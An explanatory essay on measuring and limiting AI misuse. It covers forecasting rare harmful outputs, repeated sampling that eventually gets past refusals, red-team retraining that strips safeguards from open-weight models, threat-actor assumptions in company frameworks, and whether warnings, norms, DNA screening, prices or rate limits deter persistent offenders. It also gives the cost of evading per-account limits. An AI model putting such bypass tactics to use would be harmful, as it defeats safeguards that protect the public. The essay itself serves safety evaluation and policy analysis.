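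*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often ordinary use will trigger them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents ten times as many failures for the ordinary customer as fixing 100 of these rare faults. But a 5,000-year fault is as useful as any other to an attacker who knows how to trigger it, so Zhao treats security as a separate question from reliability.

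OpenAI has become fairly good at estimating how often ordinary use will trigger bad replies. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

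### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Testers can learn more from a failed request if they measure how close it came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, does this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model produces the harmful behaviour when it responds to a given query once. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. That request has an elicitation probability of about 0.0001, but a tester who sent it once would almost certainly record a refusal.

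Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define two kinds of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of the *n* queries produces the behaviour when users send each of them once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the at-least-one formula with a separate probability for each query. The two risks can be very different. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.0001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

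To forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*).

The score rises with *p*, and it can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a forecast can never turn into a probability above 100%. The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *S* is the share of queries that score above some high value, then

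log *S* = *a* × score + *b*,

which is a straight line. They find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to queries too rare for the test to include.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, the one-in-100 query, which is more likely to succeed than 99% of the others, succeeds with probability 0.0001, and the one-in-1,000 query succeeds with probability 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a query ten times rarer scores 0.29 higher. Adding 0.29 twice to −1.93 gives the forecast score for the one-in-100,000 query.

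| How rare the query is | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| One in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| One in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2% (forecast) |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen only refusals. The forecast is that in a deployment a hundred times larger, the worst query will get an answer instead of a refusal about one time in 50.

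Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers checked forecasts from small samples against the rest. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes and models they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

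The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which puts a bell curve through all the scores and so depends mostly on typical queries. Its average error was a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The result illustrates the main claim about malicious users on a small scale, since typical queries were a poor guide to the worst one.

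The tests had two limits. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller check that used whole answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The second limit is that they never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. In the invented example, extending the line a millionfold, from 1,000 queries to a billion, would give the worst query a 29% chance of success, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

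### Asking the same question ten thousand times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these limits by measuring the chance of any harmful answer, whatever its wording. The researchers first sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they collected the model's most likely answer and 10,000 random ones.

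| Model | Harmful on the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one answer per request, but Llama complies with more requests when they are repeated enough times. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B refused most requests on all 10,000 attempts, so repeating a request doesn't always work.

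Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's chance of giving a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0001. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Overall, they matched the results of sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

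Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request's score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the subject. But using the scores for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they could reliably predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be.

The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and the researchers have not yet tried it on models that reason at length before they answer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for access by estimating rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the answers alone, with as few as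 200 evaluations. However, the behaviour they measured in those two models was giving far too long an answer, which wastes money but has little to do with misuse.

### Users who search for the worst query

All these forecasts depend on the queries in deployment resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues say they assume that both sets come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates changed substantially with the kind of prompts they sampled, and they don't offer these figures as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

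A forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries applies equally to 100,000 people who each send one and to one person who sends all of them, provided that person picks queries the way the testers did. The forecast fails when the person learns from each refusal, because they don't need 100,000 tries to find a one-in-100,000 query and may find one that the testers' method would never have produced.

A malicious user who finds the model's worst query can also repeat it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who asks about 34 times has an even chance of getting an answer, and someone who asks 220 times has a 99% chance. Even at 2023 prices, 220 answers of 750 words each would have cost 44 cents. The typical user asks once and gives up if refused, so for them the model is 98% safe even on its worst query.

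Repetition is risky on a service that a company runs, because a user who sends the same dangerous request 220 times is easy to notice and ban. The request may also produce only part of what the user needs.

Sampling real traffic doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 of a billion users were hostile and everyone chatted equally often, a random sample of a million conversations would include about one from a hostile user. Williams and colleagues also had to exclude Temporary Chats, traffic from developers' own software, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful offender's conversations would probably be among those excluded.

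Testers can instead search for the worst query themselves. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may also mislead, either by finding a failure too rare ever to matter or by getting stuck and missing a serious one. A forecast can help a company judge how many failures to expect from the public, but only a search imitates someone trying to cause one.

### Testing on behalf of a hostile expert

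The case for searching for rare failures is strongest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A refusal rate is of limited use for these models because it describes only the version the developer released, which others can modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious people as the concern.

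Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, a computing budget of at least a million dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this role, the researchers trained copies of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release the copies.

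The training helped considerably in biology, but the altered model still scored below o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, on all but one of the company's own tests, where it led by one point. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, a rival open model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could already do in biology.

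In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They write that this many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

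OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results helped OpenAI decide to release the original model.

The study may still have missed the worst case, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data and used simple tools. They also didn't give rival open models the same treatment, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The researchers warn that a series of releases, each adding a small amount of risk, could together reach a dangerous level.

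The hacking results went out of date within a year. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High, in its forthcoming Astra model. Astra is not open-weight, but open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed models at hacking.

A million-dollar adversary can stand in for a lone malicious user, who will almost never have that much to spend, because the user can benefit from someone else's work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Running the largest models still takes a lot of computing power, though, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those to stay concentrated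 among well-resourced groups.

Few developers have published similar tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports no other known case in which the developer of a leading open-weight model reported testing a hostile, retrained version before release. Some outside researchers also assume that adversaries can retrain a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, evaluates specialist biology models as if an adversary had full access to them and could train them further.

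The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, would require this kind of worst-case test before any open release of a leading model. It also recommends releasing riskier models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined that model before the company published it in full.

### Whom companies test for

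Most large AI companies have a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Whether a model is that dangerous depends partly on who it is assumed to be helping. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of malicious users in twelve companies' frameworks as of April 2026. The table compares eight of these frameworks on chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic row comes from a later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

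| Company | Least capable user described | Most capable user described |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | The same |
| Anthropic | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| G42 | Individual with introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | The same |
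| Magic | Malicious non-expert | Expert |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Well-resourced, highly skilled group |
| Microsoft | Medium skill, such as a science or engineering education | Expert with a related PhD |
| OpenAI | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Expert |

Three more of the twelve, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, describe no malicious user at all.

The companies broadly agree on testing for both beginners and experts, but they define beginners differently. A model that gives a biology graduate dangerous help may be no use to someone who took one introductory course, so it could meet Anthropic's threshold but not G42's. The baselines also differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, while Anthropic's baseline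 is 2023.

Zhang objects that many of the terms are too vague to test against, since few companies explain what makes somebody "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Anthropic has become more specific. In April, its example of a more capable threat was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. It revised that threshold in May (Anthropic, 2026), and the July version gives the budget and qualifications in the table.

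Zhang also found that developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing about whom they were guarding against, although they have the least control over their models after release. Z.AI's framework is a partial exception. It describes four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organizations with resources comparable to a developer's own, and recommends judging a model by what the last group could get it to do.

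Nearly all the descriptions concern skill and money, and few mention how long a person would keep trying, even though the most persistent users benefit mainly from being able to repeat attempts at little cost. The clearest exception is Magic, a small coding company. It describes an attack on critical infrastructure by a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing.

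The omission affects test results. Zhang asks whether a tester should count a model as capable if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in 100. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Zhang proposes that, before running any test, developers specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. A company that had to specify the attacker's time would also have to decide how many retries to allow.

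## Whether norms and warnings reach determined offenders

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can hold back people who break the rules, but everyday life depends far more on conscience and shame. Schneier sorts social pressures into four kinds: morals, reputation, laws and security systems. Morals restrain only people who feel guilt, and reputation restrains only people who care what others think. Laws work partly through fear of punishment, which does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack or never be caught. But prison also stops people from offending while they are locked up, whether or not they care about being punished. Security systems, such as locks and spam filters, don't depend on the offender's feelings.

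*Review of Liars and Outliers* summarizes Schneier's argument that morals and reputation were enough in small societies where everyone knew each other. Larger societies also needed institutions such as the police, because people could no longer find out who was trustworthy. Someone who runs an AI model alone at home has even less reason to worry about his reputation, since nobody knows what he is doing.

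Norm-based defences work through persuasion, shame, warnings or voluntary rules. If a few determined people cause most of the harm, these defences may mainly change the behaviour of people who were doing little harm.

### What a norm can remove

Suppose a public campaign halves the output of the 100,000 casual offenders in the earlier example but does not affect the 100 committed ones.

| Time per item | Items before the campaign | Items after it | Fall |
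|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 120,000 | 70,000 | 42% |
| 6 minutes | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 17% |
| 36 seconds | 21,000,000 | 20,500,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 second | 101,000,000 | 100,500,000 | 0.5% |

The percentage fall is always half of the casual offenders' share, so it shrinks as committed offenders account for more of the total. But the campaign prevents more items when they take less time to make, 500,000 at one second each compared with 50,000 at ten hours each. Preventing that many is well worthwhile if every item has its own victim, but it would make no visible difference to a large volume of spam.

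This result depends on two assumptions. One is that cheap production brings in nobody new. If there were 50 million casual offenders, as in the earlier example of the entry effect, the same campaign would again cut the total by 42%. The other is that committed offenders ignore the campaign completely. When an item takes one second to make, persuading them to make 1% fewer would prevent a million items, twice as many as halving the casual offenders' output. Even a slight response to norms among committed offenders would therefore matter a great deal, and a few field trials have looked for one.

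### Warnings about illegal images

Some of the best trials come from Australia, where researchers set up a men's fitness website and put fake advertisements for pornography on it. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that began in 2017 and used advertisements for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children. The researchers randomly assigned 419 people who tried to reach the advertised site to one of five groups. Among those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with about 50% in the groups that saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

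In the next trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Over seven months, 528 people clicked on the advertisement. Some went straight to the front page, while others first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning and 38% of those whose warning included a cartoon of a man's arrest. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes such warnings as "Effective".

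Neither result shows whether heavy offenders changed, because the researchers knew almost nothing about the participants. But in the second trial, 79% of the people who clicked past a warning and reached the front page tried to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached it. The warnings seem to have mostly deterred people who were less determined. Participants had come to a fitness website and clicked on an advertisement, so probably few of them were committed offenders.

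*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied people making real searches. From February 2021, anyone in the UK who searched Pornhub for a term associated with child sexual abuse saw a warning that such material is illegal and a referral to an anonymous helpline. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that could direct people to the same helpline.

In the year to April 2023, about 2.18 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning. Scanlan and colleagues call the 82% that triggered only one the "desist group". Their "persist group" is 5,637 sessions, about one in 390, in which the warnings seemed to have no effect. The share of searches that triggered a warning was slightly lower at the end of a session than at the beginning in sessions with up to seven warnings, but not in those with eight or more.

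The heaviest users therefore seem to have ignored the warnings, as the norm calculation assumes. But sessions with seven or more warnings received only about 2% of all warnings, while sessions with just one received 64%. On these figures, a warning that works only on casual users could still prevent most of the searches.

The figures may badly understate persistence, though, because they count browser sessions rather than people. Someone who uses private browsing starts a new session on every visit, so they can look like many people who each stopped after one warning. In 37% of the warned sessions, the forbidden search was the first thing the person did on the site. Those sessions were unusually short, and Scanlan and colleagues suggest private browsing may be why. The people with the most to hide may therefore appear to stop the soonest. Many of the people who searched once might also have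 stopped without a warning, and there is no data from before the warnings began to check this.

The chatbot probably had some effect of its own. Warnings followed 0.101% of searches in July 2021, before the chatbot, and 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running. The figure rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month. Some users may have moved their searches to other websites. Few people sought help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 490 visits to the helpline's website, and the helpline traced about 68 calls and chats to the project. Some of the callers only wanted help getting rid of the warning.

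### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) compares occasional and repeat offenders directly. The study tracked 219,052 Twitter users for six weeks after they had tried to post a reply that software classed as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt that asked whether they wanted to edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, but the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall.

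Katsaros and colleagues found that people who tried to post at least five offensive replies during the trial cancelled the first one 11% of the time, exactly as often as those who tried only once. They had expected the prompt to work less well on people who were routinely offensive. The prompted group also had 13% fewer people who reached five attempts. However, people became more likely to send a reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt.

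In the group that saw no prompts, 9% of people wrote five or more replies that would have triggered one. These repeat offenders wrote about a third of all such replies. Their true share was probably higher, because the researchers counted at most two per person per day.

The trial is good evidence that heavy offenders can sometimes be persuaded. But five rude replies in six weeks is far less than a million items a year, and the prompt was meant for people who post in the heat of the moment. It may do little to stop someone who has spent a month planning an extortion campaign, since they have already had plenty of time to reconsider.

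### Rules that people can ignore

Voluntary rules can fail even when nearly everyone follows them, because an offender may need only one person to break them. Many developers of open-weight models rely on licences that forbid harmful uses. Stable Diffusion's original licence, for instance, bars people from using the model to harass others. A company has good reason to comply because the developer could sue, but a person who runs the model at home has much less reason, since the developer can't see what he does with it. One such person can also publish a version without safeguards that anyone can use.

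Screening of DNA orders has a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is genuine and whether the sequence is dangerous, but until recently these checks were voluntary in the US. Suppose 90 out of 100 companies screen. An offender who knows which ten don't can order from one of them, so the other 90 companies' screening doesn't stop him. An offender who doesn't know has a 90% chance of approaching a company that screens, which might report him.

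*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies are lax. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognized a dangerous order, 28% of such orders placed at random would still get through. Someone who could keep trying without consequences would need fewer than four attempts on average. Screening at that level therefore deters a persistent offender only if companies report suspicious orders as well as refusing them.

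On 5 November 2026 the US government made it compulsory for researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

However, the rule applies only to federal grantees, and a lone offender is unlikely to be one. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the US and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the rules to everyone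 and that the legal text already exists.

### Norms for everyone around the offender

Defenders of norms can reply that a norm doesn't have to change the offender if it changes somebody he depends on. After a newspaper investigation, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a company that hosted spammers, although the spammers themselves never agreed to stop. Such companies have customers and reputations to lose, but they don't always act without an order from a regulator, as the car-warranty robocalls showed.

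Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that norms can also influence AI developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is his account of his own company's influence, so it is weak evidence of how much other companies have changed. But a few companies competing for the same researchers plausibly respond to this pressure more than an anonymous offender would.

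Shared norms can also help regulators act faster. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that regulators in several countries moved quickly against Grok's sexual images because almost everyone already agreed that such images were harmful. They could apply existing rules without first persuading people of the harm. The article also argues that removing images and punishing users is not enough, because the tool can still make more.

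Norms also encourage people to report what they see. If five people might notice an offender's plans and each has a 20% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If the offender uses AI in place of four of those people, the chance falls to 20%. This defence gets weaker as AI replaces accomplices, unless the AI company notices the plans instead.

A norm can also shrink the audience. False news spreads less if followers refuse to share it, however keen the original poster is. In the Twitter trial, 2.9% of replies from people outside the experiment were offensive when the post had triggered a prompt, compared with 3.1% for similar posts in the unprompted group. But a smaller audience doesn't help the victim of a threat or an extortion demand.

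Norms are most useful where casual users do much of the harm. In the spring sample of Grok images, a norm that halved the requests from one-time users would have prevented 22% of the sexualized images, slightly more than banning the nine most active users would have.

### Measures that don't need consent

Other measures work whether or not the offender agrees with them. The next table shows the effect of three such measures, and of the earlier campaign, on the example population when an item takes one second to make and the total is 101 million. The assumptions are invented, but they show how differently the measures affect the most active people.

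| Measure | Items remaining | Fall | Legitimate users most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that halves casual output | 100.5 million | 0.5% | Hardly anyone |
| Identity check that keeps out half of the committed offenders | 51 million | 50% | People without documents or with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Price of one cent an item, if each committed offender can spend $1,000 a year | 11 million | 89% | Anyone who needs large volumes |
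| Limit of 100 items a day for each person | 4.7 million | 95% | Anyone who needs large volumes |

At one cent per item, a casual user who makes ten items a year would pay ten cents, while a committed offender would pay $10,000 for a million items. A charity sending a million emails would also pay $10,000. Prices also do little to stop profitable crimes such as extortion.

A daily limit barely affects ordinary people, but its strength depends on how well the service checks who is opening an account. A committed offender could get round the limit in the table with 28 accounts. Getting past the phone checks for all of them would cost $2.80 at the UK price of $0.10 each, and only about $138 even in Japan. A stricter identity check would make the limit much harder to evade, but it would also exclude more innocent people.

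Another reason for caution, according to Schneier, is that people who break a society's rules are sometimes right. His examples include those who helped enslaved people escape in the American South before the Civil War. An identity check that exposes a scammer can also expose a dissident, and a government that writes bad rules can use the same system to enforce them.

Prices, limits and identity checks also need somebody to operate them, so they don't work on a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can avoid that problem by restricting who gets the model. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He wrote that the existing filters were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces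 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic adopted this pause voluntarily, but it was binding on everyone who might have misused the models, including people whom no warning would have deterred. Legitimate customers also have to wait, and Anthropic gives up sales.

The benefit may not last long if other companies don't do the same. Amodei says that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An offender who can wait that long may get a similar model from another company or download one. Besides voluntary action, Amodei's essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside audits.

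Buyers and governments can also pressure companies outside their direct control. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the US made DNA synthesis screening a condition of access to its market, suppliers elsewhere might adopt it to keep their American customers. This would bring in many companies that voluntary codes have not persuaded, though a supplier with no American customers would still have little reason to screen.

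Resilience, or being able to survive an attack, doesn't require identifying the offender or controlling his tools. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a US biosecurity strategy that covers detection, response and recovery as well as prevention. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Public money covers most of the cost, and legitimate researchers can carry on as before, but these preparations don't help victims of fake sexual images.
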